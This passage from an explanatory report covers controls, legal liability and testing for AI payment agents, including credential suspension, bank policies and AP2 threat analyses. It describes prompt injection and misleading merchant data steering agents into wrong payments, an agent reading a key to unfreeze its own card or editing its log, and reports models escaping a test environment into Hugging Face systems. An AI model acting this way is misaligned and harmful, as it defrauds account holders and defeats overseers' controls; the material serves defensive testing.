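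The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of paying late and the assumed chance of missing the deadline. If paying late costs €5,000 instead of €100, as it might for a tax bill, suspension in the middle row costs about €305, slightly more than letting the agent continue. The firm then needs a way to pay by hand within the hour, which would make a missed deadline much less likely.

The choice also depends on how well the bookkeeper investigates. If she has seen so many false alarms that she restores a compromised agent half the time, suspending in the middle row costs €178 instead of €60, and destroying the credential is cheaper. The two options cost the same when she makes this mistake about 23% of the time. Frequent false alarms therefore cost more than the roughly €25 each one wastes, because they make her more likely to miss a real one.

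### Who may restore access

It should be easier to stop an agent than to restart it. The bookkeeper, the bank and an automatic monitor should each be able to suspend the agent's credential without the others' approval, since a mistaken suspension usually does little harm. Only a named person who has looked at the evidence should be able to restore it, using a device the agent can't operate. For larger sums, a second person should have to agree.

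A firm can accidentally give an agent the power to lift its own suspension. On services such as Stripe and Bitnob, a business can reactivate a frozen card with a single software request. If the agent can read the key that authorises such requests, it can unfreeze its own card. The firm should keep that key away from the agent, as it does with the power to raise a spending limit. Bitnob may also require a compliance review before it reactivates a card frozen for fraud, which adds a check the agent can't satisfy alone.

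The bookkeeper needs the refused request, the document that prompted it, and the bank's own list of payments. She also has to ask the bank about any payment whose outcome is unknown. She can't treat the agent's explanation as evidence, because a manipulated agent may give a sincere but wrong one.

| What she finds | Whether to restore access | Which mandate applies |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread one digit, and the verifier refused the payment | Yes, after correcting the cause | The old one, if its deadline hasn't passed |
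| A supplier has really changed banks | Yes, after someone confirms it on a known phone number | A new one with the new account |
| An attacker's text reached the agent | No; issue a new credential after closing that route | A new one |
| She can't find a cause | No; let the credential end at the set time | A new one, preferably with tighter limits |

The old mandate can apply after a suspension only if the task is the same and the limits were right. Its spending record has to carry over. In the example, the agent has €3,000 and two payments left, not the original €4,200 and three. If the software resets the counters when it restores access, the agent could pay the first supplier again. The deadline should also stay the same. If it is past 17:00, someone has to decide whether the firm still wants the agent to make the payments, and that decision is a new mandate.

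Requests made before the alarm may still be queued, and restoring access could release them. If the firm gives the restored mandate a new version number, as in Shajari's trading example, the verifier can refuse every request queued under the old number, including the one that caused the alarm.

If a Coinbase customer revokes the agent's connection instead of setting its limit to 0, the agent needs her consent again to reconnect. This is slower, but she has to choose again on the approval screen which portfolios the agent may use, which is a reason to prefer revocation after a serious alarm.

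The bookkeeper should let the restored agent pay the €900 invoice first and check the payment in the bank's records. If it is correct, the agent can pay the €2,100 invoice.

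## What banks permit and who bears a loss

In October 2026, several large US banks said they would refuse instructions from AI agents. Restoring an agent's access achieves nothing if the bank refuses its instructions. The banks mainly object to agents that log in with a customer's password. Some customers had begun giving agents their login details, and in September Meta had launched Muse, a personal assistant that can manage spending.

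### Restrictions on outside agents

The banks still allow some *open banking*, in which a customer authorises another company to fetch data through a connection the bank provides, without sharing her password. Most of the entries below come from National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), and those on Bank of America come from The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026).

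| Institution | What it blocks | What it permits or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents that log in as the customer | Reading balances and other data through providers such as Plaid |
| Citigroup | Third-party agents that log in or make transactions on its platforms | Limited read-only access through certain open banking providers |
| Bank of America | Agents' access to consumer deposits, until it has rules on liability | Payments that a person approves |
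| Charles Schwab | Unauthorised agents, including Muse | Connections, still in development, that can read data but not move money |
| Morgan Stanley | Third-party agents on its platforms | Data connections for corporate clients' agents |
| Wells Fargo | Nothing in general, but it may block particular tools | Agents, at the customer's own risk |

Morgan Stanley had announced its data connections in June. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Morgan Stanley* (2026), they let clients' agents get information directly from the platforms companies use to manage their employees' shares. The bank planned to extend them from a few clients to all 3,400 by the following year. So the same bank can allow agents to use a connection it controls while refusing those that log in with a customer's password.

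Schwab's planned connections use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI programs to outside tools and data. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that the protocol doesn't make a connection read-only. Schwab has to do that through the permissions it grants.

There is little evidence of harm so far. Axios, a news site, reported that some agents had contacted banks' call centres or appeared to act independently of their users, but it didn't name its sources. According to Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts*, Morgan Stanley told Axios that it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money. Each week Schwab blocks 10 to 20 attempts to move money, which its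 chief executive, Rick Wurster, says isn't many.

### Security and deposits

The banks' security argument is strong. When an agent uses a customer's password, the bank can't distinguish the agent from the customer, so it can't set separate limits for the agent. National Law Review also lists the risks of fake agents, agents that change who receives a payment, and fraudsters who manipulate an agent's instructions. Bank of America adds that customers may be unable to trace money an agent has moved.

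Banks also profit when customers leave money where it is. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, while alternatives an agent might find pay 3.3% to 5%. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo estimates that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, according to The Paypers. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. In The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*, Danny Lohrfink, cofounder of the software company Wealth.com, also says that banks benefit from the friction of moving money, although he thinks a person should approve every wire transfer.

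A customer with $10,000 in such an account earns $10 a year and could earn $330 to $500 elsewhere. If an agent with her password might lose the whole $10,000, the extra interest justifies the risk only when the chance of that loss is below about 3% to 5% a year. But she could get most of the extra interest by moving the money once herself, perhaps after a read-only agent finds the best rates. Under the banks' rules, she loses the option of having an agent keep moving the money as rates change.

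A bank that lets agents read data but not move money may be trying to prevent theft or to keep deposits. A better test of its motive would be whether it eventually lets agents transfer money between accounts in the customer's own name, including accounts at other banks. The risk of theft would be low if the bank checked who owned the receiving account, but the bank would still lose the deposit when the money went to another bank. If a bank still refused these transfers after settling who was liable, the refusal would be hard to defend on security grounds.

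David Sacks, a technology investor, argues that banks should support agents directed by their users. In The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), he cites the American Express connection in Muse, which lets users grant, limit and revoke access. He considers read-only access a sensible interim step and agrees that giving an agent full access with a user's password is riskier.

US regulation may partly determine what banks permit. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that would have required banks to share customers' data for free with third parties the customers authorise. A court blocked enforcement, and the bureau sent a revised proposal for White House review in August 2026. Open questions include who counts as a customer's authorised representative and whether banks may charge fees. National Law Review suggests that a final rule could give banks both the legal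 basis and the financial incentive to let agents connect with limited permissions.

### Banks' controls on their own agents

Banks have also restricted the agents they run themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters reported the banks' response in November, and Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* reproduces much of that report. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and the number of sources varies from claim to claim.

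| Measure | What the banks are doing | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Separating agents from critical systems | Four |
| Logins | Giving agents fewer credentials and limiting the activities and systems they are authorised to access | Two |
| Records | Keeping passwords, activity records and security controls out of agents' reach | Three |
| Time | Limiting how long an agent can keep working | One |
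| Volume | Limiting how much work an agent can do | One |
| Kill switches | Reviewing ways to disconnect an agent and find the processes it started | Four |
| Backup | Testing other ways to process loans, detect fraud and review financial crime | One |

The banks are reviewing kill switches and still studying how to detect an agent that has started using an employee's login, so they may not have a working version of either. Some of the controls on records and passwords existed before July, and banks have since tested or extended them.

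Records need protection because an agent that can edit its own history could hide a bad payment. A firm with one bookkeeper can do this cheaply by sending the broker's log to storage that the agent can't write to. The banks' backup procedures serve the same purpose as having the bookkeeper ready to pay the invoices by hand.

One source told Reuters that banks are treating agents more like employees, with defined credentials, permissions and limits. This could give agents too much power by assigning them broad job roles. However, cash.ch's *Insider*, a German version of the Reuters report, describes agents that have access only to the systems and data their task requires, which is least privilege.

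### Notice to the bank under Regulation E

In the United States, Regulation E limits what consumers can lose through unauthorised electronic transfers from their accounts. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the means of access, such as a card or a password. Under the official commentary, this applies even if the person exceeds the authority the consumer gave, as when a relative who was told to withdraw $100 takes $400. The exception ends when the consumer notifies the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

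Suppose a customer gives an agent her bank password so that it can pay bills of up to $100.

| Day | What happens | Who bears the loss, as between her and the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The agent sends a stranger $400 | She does |
| Tuesday | She tells the agent to stop and deletes its app | |
| Wednesday | A copy of the agent, still running on a server, sends $300 | She does |
| Thursday | She tells the bank that the agent may no longer make transfers | |
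| Friday | The copy sends $500 | The bank does |

Her instruction on Tuesday didn't change her position with the bank, but calling the bank that day would have reduced her share of the loss from $700 to $400. Revoking access through the agent's own settings wouldn't change her position either unless she also notified the bank. She should also change her password, and doing so earlier might have stopped the last two transfers. She should check her statements too, because she may have to bear later losses if she doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it.

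In the notice, the customer should name the agent and the company that runs it, list the accounts the agent could reach, and ask the bank to cancel any device or login the agent has used. National Law Review advises banks to prepare for such calls by giving staff a script for recording these details and making it possible to replace credentials on request. The customer should also write down the time of the call.

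A bank may take some time to act on a customer's notice that a delegate is no longer authorised. The version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) that applied from May treated transactions by a customer's appointed delegate as authorised until the bank had been told otherwise and had a reasonable opportunity to respond, unless the law provided differently. Regulation E's exception ends as soon as the consumer gives notice. A consumer who calls to withdraw her agent's authority therefore has a good argument that the bank should bear the loss if the agent makes a transfer ten minutes later.

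According to Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), from 24 November the bank may treat requests made through an AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. Under Chase's terms from January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports similar changes at Citi, Citizens and PNC.

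Until the customer gives notice, these terms mostly repeat what Regulation E already implies. They can't remove her protection once she has, because federal law doesn't let consumers waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which the regulation implements. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) also cautions that the banks' warnings don't automatically override consumer law.

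The regulation was written with people in mind, and software isn't legally a person. A bank could argue that the customer gave access to the company behind the agent, or that a program on her own computer is a tool and she made the transfer herself. Under either argument, she would bear the loss. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, has itself warned that the usual limit on consumers' liability may not apply when agents are involved.

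Prompt injection is harder to classify. If an attacker tricks the agent into revealing the customer's password and then logs in himself, she can argue that his transfers are unauthorised because she never gave him access. If he tricks the agent into sending the money, the bank can argue that she authorised the program that made the transfer. No settled rule covers the second case, although the attacker does much the same thing in both. Regulators have indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

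### Recurring transfers and credit cards

A separate rule in Regulation E lets a consumer stop a transfer that she has authorised in advance to recur at regular intervals. She has to tell the bank at least three business days before the transfer's scheduled date. If she phones, the bank may require written confirmation within 14 days. To stop a subscription payment due on Friday 4 December 2026, for example, she has to tell the bank by Tuesday 1 December.

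This right helps with a recurring debit that an agent set up, which may continue after the agent loses its access. If the agent decides each month whether to pay, each payment is a new transfer, and she needs to withdraw the agent's authority. Either way, she may still owe the seller $20 a month.

Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but the limit doesn't apply if whoever used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. According to a legal overview published by Mondaq, this exception arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions, since the merchant sees a valid card and has no reason to doubt it. Card agreements can also address this explicitly. One from Citibank makes the cardholder pay for transactions by anyone she lets use the account, even if she didn't intend to be responsible for them.

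A card gives a buyer more protection than a transfer because she can dispute goods that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. If the dispute succeeds, the card issuer credits her account and the merchant normally bears the loss. Suppose her agent has a $100 limit but buys $400 shoes. If the shop sends the wrong size, she has a good case. If it sends what the agent ordered, her complaint is about the agent, and she may have to rely on the shop's returns policy.

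Under both regulations, a transaction is unauthorised only if the consumer receives no benefit from it. If an agent buys the shoes after she has withdrawn its authority, she should return them or refuse delivery, because wearing them would weaken her claim considerably.

### Transfers from business accounts

Regulation E doesn't protect businesses. In the United States, their bank transfers are covered by Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same form. A bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a password and a code from a second device. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the customer is generally liable for the payment even if nobody authorised it. A firm that gave its agent both the password and the code would therefore bear almost any loss the agent caused.

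One useful defence for the firm is a written agreement with the bank, or a written instruction to it, that restricts which payments the bank may accept. The bank also has to comply with that restriction for the payment to bind the firm. A US firm with the same three suppliers could instruct its bank in writing to accept payments from the agent's login only if they go to those three accounts and total no more than $4,200. If the bank agreed and then paid $9,000 to a stranger, it could no longer rely on having checked the password and the code. The firm should get the bank's agreement first, since the bank doesn't have to follow an instruction that conflicts with their existing contract or arrives too late to act on.

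The mandate gains a legal effect when the bank agrees to enforce its $4,200 budget, because the bank may then have to bear the loss from an overspend. While the mandate exists only in the firm's software, the bank has done nothing wrong if the firm's own verifier fails to enforce the budget.

To cancel a payment order, the firm has to notify the bank in time to give it a reasonable opportunity to act before it accepts the order. Once the bank has accepted the order, the firm generally needs the bank's consent, and often the cooperation of the recipient's bank.

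### Consent and irrevocability in the EU

The firm with three euro invoices comes under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2). A payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the payment provider. The payer can withdraw consent to one payment or to a series, and any later payment in that series is then unauthorised. As in the United States, telling only the agent is unlikely to withdraw consent, because the payer and the provider also agree on how to withdraw it.

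Consent can't be withdrawn after the order becomes irrevocable. When that happens depends on the type of payment:

| Type of payment | Last moment to revoke |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transfer | Before the payer's bank receives the order |
| Transfer scheduled for a later date | End of the business day before that date |
| Direct debit | End of the business day before the agreed date |
| Transfer through a licensed payment service | Before the payer consents to that service starting it |

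If the agent sends the €900 payment to the bank at 13:06 and the bookkeeper withdraws consent at 13:07, she is too late to cancel it and can only ask for a recall. If the agent had scheduled the payment for Monday, she could have cancelled it until the bank's close of business on Friday.

For an unauthorised payment, the bank normally has to refund the payer by the end of the next business day. It can make the payer bear up to €50 if someone used a lost or stolen credential, and the whole loss if the payer was grossly negligent. Giving a password to an agent against the bank's terms might count as gross negligence. PSD2 lets businesses and banks agree on different rules for liability and revocation, so a business should read its contract before relying on any of this.

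EU law also makes it harder for banks to block all outside software. Customers have a right to let licensed companies start payments from their online accounts, and banks can refuse those companies access only for objective reasons related to fraud or unauthorised use. This right doesn't cover an unlicensed agent that types in the customer's password, so anyone building a payment agent for European customers will usually need a licence or a licensed partner.

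Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. It still needed formal adoption and then a transition period of more than a year, so PSD2 continued to govern payments in 2026. The new rules would require payment providers to refund customers who pay a fraudster posing as their provider. A forged invoice that misleads an agent is a different fraud, so the firm shouldn't count on that refund to cover it.

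### Card networks and promises to cover errors

Visa and Mastercard have issued rules or guidance for agent payments. According to Mondaq, these aim to slow adoption, get users to define precisely what they delegate, and keep transactions secure. Visa requires registration. It also requires any platform that lets users place orders through agents to authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction.

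These duties would require a platform to block the $400 shoe purchase if the user had set a limit of $100. If it fails to, the network may penalize it, but the penalties don't reimburse the user, who still has to claim against the platform herself. Following the network's rules doesn't protect a platform from such a claim either.

Few companies promise to cover an agent's mistakes. Kiplinger describes American Express as the only card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. Customers should check whether that protection covers the agent they use and purchases that were unwise rather than incorrect. Citi doesn't add to customers' liability when they use its own AI tools. Wells Fargo holds customers who give someone else access to their accounts responsible for what that person does, including through the bank's own AI tools.

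Robinhood, a brokerage, keeps agents' money in separate accounts with spending limits and a kill switch, but leaves the risk with the customer, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Retailers are protecting themselves too. Target's customer agreement treats purchases made through agents as authorised by the customer.

### An overspend with a valid credential

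If an agent uses a valid credential but exceeds its mandate, the user usually bears the loss first and then has to find someone who owes her compensation.

| How the agent paid | Who usually bears the overspend first | What can shift it |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a US consumer's account | The user | Notice to the bank before the transfer |
| US credit card | The user | A successful dispute, which normally moves the loss to the merchant |
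| Transfer from a US business account | The business | The bank's failure to follow the agreed procedure or a written restriction |
| Transfer from an EU account | The user, if the payment counts as authorised or she was grossly negligent | Proof that she hadn't consented in the agreed form, or had withdrawn consent in time |

The merchant can generally keep the money if it delivered what the agent ordered, unless the customer has a right to return the goods. Mondaq warns merchants that customers who dislike an agent's choice may claim that the delivery failed. A merchant that loses too many disputes may also pay penalties or lose its card-processing service. Large merchants can use contracts to require the platform to compensate them, but small ones may lack the bargaining power.

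The law is least settled on the platform's liability. US payment law divides losses between customers and banks fairly clearly but doesn't cover claims against the agent's provider. Courts would have to apply general contract and agency law to what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. If the platform's software paid $400 for shoes, a user who had chosen a $100 limit from the platform's menu would have a strong claim, but one who had only told the agent to find "good shoes at a sensible price" probably wouldn't.

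A Mondaq overview gives a harder example, in which an agent books a flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves an hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch a connection. The traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition, and the platform could reply that she never asked for a longer connection. The overview recommends specifying how much discretion the agent has and asking the user to approve unusual merchants or amounts. Asking her to review every seller's terms would reduce disputes further but remove much of the reason for using an agent.

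A user who wins a claim against the platform may not recover all her money, because software companies often limit their liability by contract. Suppose she pays $20 a month and the platform's terms cap compensation at a year's fees. If the cap is enforceable, she could recover at most $240 of the $300 overspend. If the agent had taken $10,000, she would still lose $9,760. The limits that a bank or card issuer enforces therefore protect her better than a claim against the platform.

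To support a claim that she should bear a smaller loss, she should keep the mandate as she approved it, the verifier's record of each decision, the bank's confirmation of each payment, and a record of when she withdrew access. A signed AP2 mandate could help prove what she agreed to, but not that she told the bank to stop.

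## Testing the limits and measuring the losses they allow

A firm can find most faults in its limits with little effort by sending the verifier payment requests it should refuse. The tests should use the agent's credential but bypass the language model, because if the model doesn't attempt a wrong payment, the test can't show whether the verifier would have allowed it.

Testing can fail to reveal that an agent has no payee limit, because the model alone may rarely pay a forbidden payee. For *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) ran a public contest in which people tried to make a simulated bank's agent send money where it shouldn't, then replayed their 4,371 attacks on 14 models. At the three levels where the policy allowed some payees and forbade others, the models alone paid a forbidden one in 140 of 76,842 runs, or about 0.18%. At that rate, a firm that tried 300 attacks on its agent would probably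 see no wrong payment even if it had no payee limit. With a deterministic check in front of the payment tool, none of 69,297 runs at those levels paid a forbidden payee. Uchibeke's company, APort, developed the check, and he didn't test ordinary tasks, so the results don't show how often it would block legitimate payments.

### A test plan for the invoice agent

The firm can run the tests in its bank's test environment, or with small sums and accounts it owns. It should first confirm that the three correct payments go through, since a verifier that refuses everything would pass most of the tests below. Each test starts from a fresh copy of the mandate and changes one thing about a valid request, so a refusal has only one likely cause.

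| Test | What to send | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payee | The €900 for B-352, first to an unknown account, then to the supplier of C-2041 | The verifier refuses both |
| Excess amount | €900.01 for B-352 | The verifier refuses it |
| Repeated request | The correct €900 payment twice with one identifier, then again with a new identifier | The bank records one payment of €900 |
| Split payments | Two payments of €450 for B-352 | The verifier refuses both |
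| Expired token | A correct payment just after the token expires at 13:30 UTC, while the mandate is still open | The verifier refuses it |
| Revoked token | A correct payment for an unpaid invoice, after revocation | The verifier refuses it, gives revocation as the reason and reserves no money |
| Revocation during a payment | A revocation after the bank receives the €900 payment but before it replies | No new payment starts, and the €900 stays reserved until the bank confirms the outcome |
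| Unauthorised restoration | Requests from the agent's credential to lift a suspension and raise the budget | Neither setting changes, and the log records both attempts |

The second payee in the first test is a genuine supplier, so the test catches a verifier that checks payees and amounts separately. For every test, the firm should look at the bank's records as well as the verifier's reply.

Split payments can cause losses even without an attacker. Zhou and Zhang point out that after a timeout, an agent may change the request, divide it or use another tool, so the new attempt no longer carries the old identifier. Requiring exact amounts prevents this for the invoices, but the office-supplies agent is limited only by a €1,000 budget. Suppose its €640 order for a printer times out after the shop has accepted it, and the agent tries again with two payments of €320. The ledger still holds €640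 in reserve, so the first €320 fits within the budget and the second doesn't. The firm has overpaid by €320 without exceeding the budget. Tying every payment to a purchase order number and capping the total for each order would prevent this.

Whether a revocation stops a pending payment depends on timing, so one test isn't enough. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) works through a $50,000 trade that a blockchain holds for 64 blocks before carrying it out. A revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final. If the owner revokes 5 blocks into the hold, the revocation is final at block 25 and stops the trade. If she waits until block 50, it isn't final until about block 70, too late to stop the trade. The cutoff is therefore around block 44, the 64-block hold minus the 20-block delay. A firm whose broker holds payments for ten minutes can find its own cutoff by revoking after two, five, eight and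 nine minutes in separate tests.

For the restoration test, Surapani and colleagues offer a useful model in which an agent is registered, active, suspended or retired. The firm can try each forbidden change of state, including reactivating a retired agent, which nobody should be able to do. Surapani and colleagues also recommend fresh approval when somebody adds a tool, changes what a tool accepts or lets the agent delegate. It makes sense to repeat the whole plan at those times, and also when the model or its prompt changes.

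A firm that buys software that follows a published protocol still needs to test its limits and measure the losses they allow. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) found 14 flaws in the sample code for AP2 v0.2.0, including unenforced payee limits and missing checks that a request was fresh. The researchers confirmed one flaw on a running server and the others by examining the code. A firm that copied the sample might fail the first test in the table.

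### Refusals, excess permissions and revocation delay

The pass conditions show whether the limits work on particular requests. Three measurements show the downsides of the limits and how quickly the firm can withdraw access.

The **wrongful refusal rate** is the share of legitimate requests that the verifier refuses. A short test with no wrongful refusals is weak evidence that this rate is low. A common rule of thumb, which Uchibeke also uses, puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate at about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* independent trials without a failure. Sixty varied invoices without a wrongful refusal are therefore compatible with a true rate of 5%.

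The causes of false alarms matter as much as their rate. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), 15 of 22 runs with false alarms had them because the user had named the recipient only in ordinary text, which the list of allowed recipients didn't take into account. A firm with that problem should improve the form where people enter payees rather than loosen the limit.

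An agent can sometimes finish a task even after one of its actions is refused. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested an enforcement system on simulated airline and retail customer service. The agent still completed the task in 52 of the 68 airline trials with a refusal, and in 108 of the 131 retail trials. The firm should record both how many tasks involve a refusal and how many of those the agent still completes, because a refusal followed by a correct payment does much less harm than leaving a supplier unpaid.

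**Excess permissions.** The firm can compare the permissions it granted with those the agent used in successful runs, weighting each permission by its risk, as Noyan does. Some of those runs need to include faults that the agent recovers from. For example, an agent may need to look up a payment's status only after a lost connection, so that permission would look unnecessary if every connection worked during testing.

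To measure the time from revocation to the last accepted payment, the firm needs a special mandate that allows, say, 120 payments of one cent to its own savings account. It sends one every second for two minutes, revokes access after the first minute, and reads the payment times from the bank's records. If the revocation was at 13:07:00 and the last accepted payment at 13:07:04, the delay was between four and five seconds. The revocation time and the payment times have to come from synchronised clocks.

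*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) measured how long a broker took to refuse every request after a revocation. The broker checked for revocations every five seconds. The longest delay was 5.2 seconds and the average was 2.6, roughly half the interval between checks, as one would expect. An agent that pays €50 every ten seconds could make at most one more payment in that time.

The figure is misleading if one of several verifiers never learns of the revocation. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) set up eight gateways that controlled access to an agent's tools. Two relay servers each passed revocations to four of the gateways. The researchers then blocked one relay's connection to its gateways. Both relays acknowledged and stored the revocation, but 112 of 225 later requests still took effect.

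That share follows from the design, since the blocked relay's gateways handled 112 of the requests, and doesn't measure how often such faults occur. But it does show that an acknowledgement isn't enough. Liu and colleagues count a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and a separate record shows that no forbidden action took effect during a set period. If the agent can use a card, a wallet and a bank account, the firm has to run its one-cent test on each.

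### Threats to AP2 before anyone signs

The tests so far assume that the mandate matches what the principal wanted. In their August 2026 analysis of AP2 v0.2, Aviv and colleagues concentrate on how the two might differ. They divided a transaction into five phases, from setting up keys to keeping records for disputes, and described five ways to deploy the protocol. These included one shopping agent dealing with one merchant, a marketplace acting for many sellers, and agents on both sides of a transaction sharing a tool server. For each, they considered who might attack, by what route, with what access and for what purpose. They identified 48 threats in five families.

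| What goes wrong | Threats | Rated high | Main mitigations for the high-rated ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mandate doesn't mean what the user intended | 10 | 2 | Compare the draft with the user's limits in ordinary software, and show the exact maximum and any missing payee limit |
| A verifier credits an action to the wrong party | 9 | 1 | Check the role of whoever makes each request |
| A role relies on the wrong software or contacts | 13 | 3 | Approve and record changes to prompts, tie each tool to one server, and refuse older protocol versions |
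| The parties lose track of the transaction's true state | 9 | 1 | Accept information about fraud risk only from a signed, authorised source |
| Records can't show who was responsible | 7 | 1 | Keep each merchant's data separate, and name the merchant in the log |

The ratings average two scores out of ten, one for the general severity of a software flaw and one for features of agents that make it worse, such as autonomy. The researchers multiply the average by 0.97 because they demonstrated the attacks themselves and didn't observe them in real use. For a threat that corrupts the information an agent reads before a mandate is signed, the result is

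0.97 × (8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 = 7.2.

Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high. Eight threats reached that band in at least one type of deployment, before any mitigation.

Eight outside experts rated a sample of 25 threats and chose values that gave the same band in 111 of 120 cases. This is good agreement, but a small change in a rating can move a threat into a different band. In the example, lowering one of the ten agent-related factors by a single step would give a score of 6.9, which counts as medium. The scores also don't estimate how often anyone will attempt an attack.

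Aviv and colleagues found no complete public AP2 deployment to examine, so they built a testbed covering all five types. The threats they demonstrated on it included all eight that were rated high. This shows the attacks can work, but a real wallet or card network might stop some of them. They also wrote a scanner that looks for the threats in a developer's code and running software. With every part switched on, it found 14 of the 18 cases they tried, so software that passes the scan could still be vulnerable.

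In one demonstration, the user wants a camera for at most $50. Misleading information from the merchant leads the agent to draft a mandate for up to $80 with no restriction on the payee, and the user approves it. The merchant then charges $80. Nobody has forged anything, and every verifier correctly accepts the payment. The researchers conclude that valid signatures don't establish that a purchase reflects what the user intended, because signatures protect a mandate's contents only after someone has chosen them.

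The firm can add a test to its plan in which someone prepares a draft mandate with C-2041 at €2,400 instead of €2,100. The software should refuse to show the draft for approval because the amount doesn't match the accounting records. If the software relies on the bookkeeper to notice the error, the firm should measure how often she does.

### Wrong payments from an approved batch

A principal may also approve more than one version of a batch, which lets a compromised agent mix them. Suppose the firm expects that one supplier might change banks while the bookkeeper is away. It approves an alternative account for each supplier but allows at most one replacement. Later it decides which supplier's account has changed, but the payments fall due before that decision can reach the verifier.

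*ActWithin* calculates how much an attacker could misdirect in that situation. Its example has four payments, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units, and the correct plan replaces only the payee of the largest. The payer could limit either the total amount or the number of payments whose payees are replaced.

| Limit on replacements | What the attacker can pay wrongly | Total |
|---|---|---|
| At most 12 units | The old payee of the 12, and the replacement payees of all three 4s | 24 |
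| At most one replacement | The old payee of the 12, and the replacement payee of one 4 | 16 |

The amount limit can't be lower than 12, or it would block the correct plan. But a limit of 12 also lets through three small replacements, which no approved plan contains. A limit on the number of replacements stops that combination.

No rule could reduce the 16-unit loss without blocking an approved plan. The attacker can carry out the plan that replaces the second payment, and the verifier has to accept it because it can't detect that the payer chose a different plan. When each replacement has the same amount as the original payment and the plans allow up to *q* replacements, the unavoidable loss is the sum of the 2*q* largest payments.

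For the three invoices with one replacement allowed, the limit on number puts €2,100 + €1,200 = €3,300 at risk. A €2,100 limit on the amount would put the full €4,200 at risk, because the other two invoices also total €2,100. If the firm approves no alternative accounts, nothing is at risk, which is a strong reason to make a supplier wait a day for a new mandate.

The result assumes that the attacker controls the agent but can't forge signatures, that one trusted system counts every successful payment, and that each approved payment can go through only once. If the verifier can check which plan is current before the payments are due, this loss is avoidable. The bound is the worst-case loss before any refund, and doesn't measure how likely an attack is.

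When a quarter of the payments could be replaced, the advantage over an amount limit was 16% to 17% for batches of 16 to 64 payments from a simulated dataset, and 10% to 13% for similar batches from a second source. It fell to 2.7% when the researchers kept the second source's original payment scenarios, and it disappears if all the amounts are equal. An ordinary limit on the number of replacements, set correctly by hand, works just as well as the method. Three of the four researchers are affiliated with FluxA, and the team hasn't tested the method with AP2.

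### Agents as buyers

Even when the mandate is right and the verifier enforces it perfectly, the limits only cap what the agent can lose and don't ensure that it spends wisely. At the level of Uchibeke's contest that allowed a single payee, 809 of the 1,293 attack prompts got all 14 models to pay that payee. Uchibeke doesn't judge whether those payments were legitimate, and a payee limit would allow them either way.

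Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, tested how well agents buy. They gave 12 models 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest, and 76 financial research questions with live data. The agents bought data with small payments in real USDC, under a budget for each task, and had to report their expenses. The authors work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway they used to run the models.

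| Model | Payment tasks passed, of 80 | Tasks with a payment or budget error | Average research score, of 100 | Estimated waste per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 0 | 74 | $21.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78 | 0 | 68 | $24.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 0 | 69 | $32.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58 | 12 | 54 | $58.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 26 | 42 | $70.8 |

Two simple tricks accounted for 112 of the 141 times a seller cheated an agent. Asking the agent to pay again for data it had already bought worked in 52 of 108 attempts, and quoting more than the listed price worked in 60 of 343. Models from the same company could behave very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests it received to pay again, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine of its own.

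The waste figures need careful reading. If a payment task fails, Chen and colleagues count its whole cost as waste, including the cost of running the model. For a research answer, they count the share of points it missed, so an answer that costs $2 and scores 80 out of 100 wastes $0.40. They then assume that the client spends half of every $100 on each kind of task. Claude Fable 5.2 wasted 2.7% of its spending on payments and 39.2% on research, which gives

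50 × 0.027 + 50 × 0.392 ≈ $21.

More than $19 of this is the cost of running the model on research answers that missed points, and dishonest sellers took almost none of it. The ranking at the top is uncertain because the 95% interval for Claude Fable 5.2 runs from $12.5 to $29.4 and includes the next two models' estimates.

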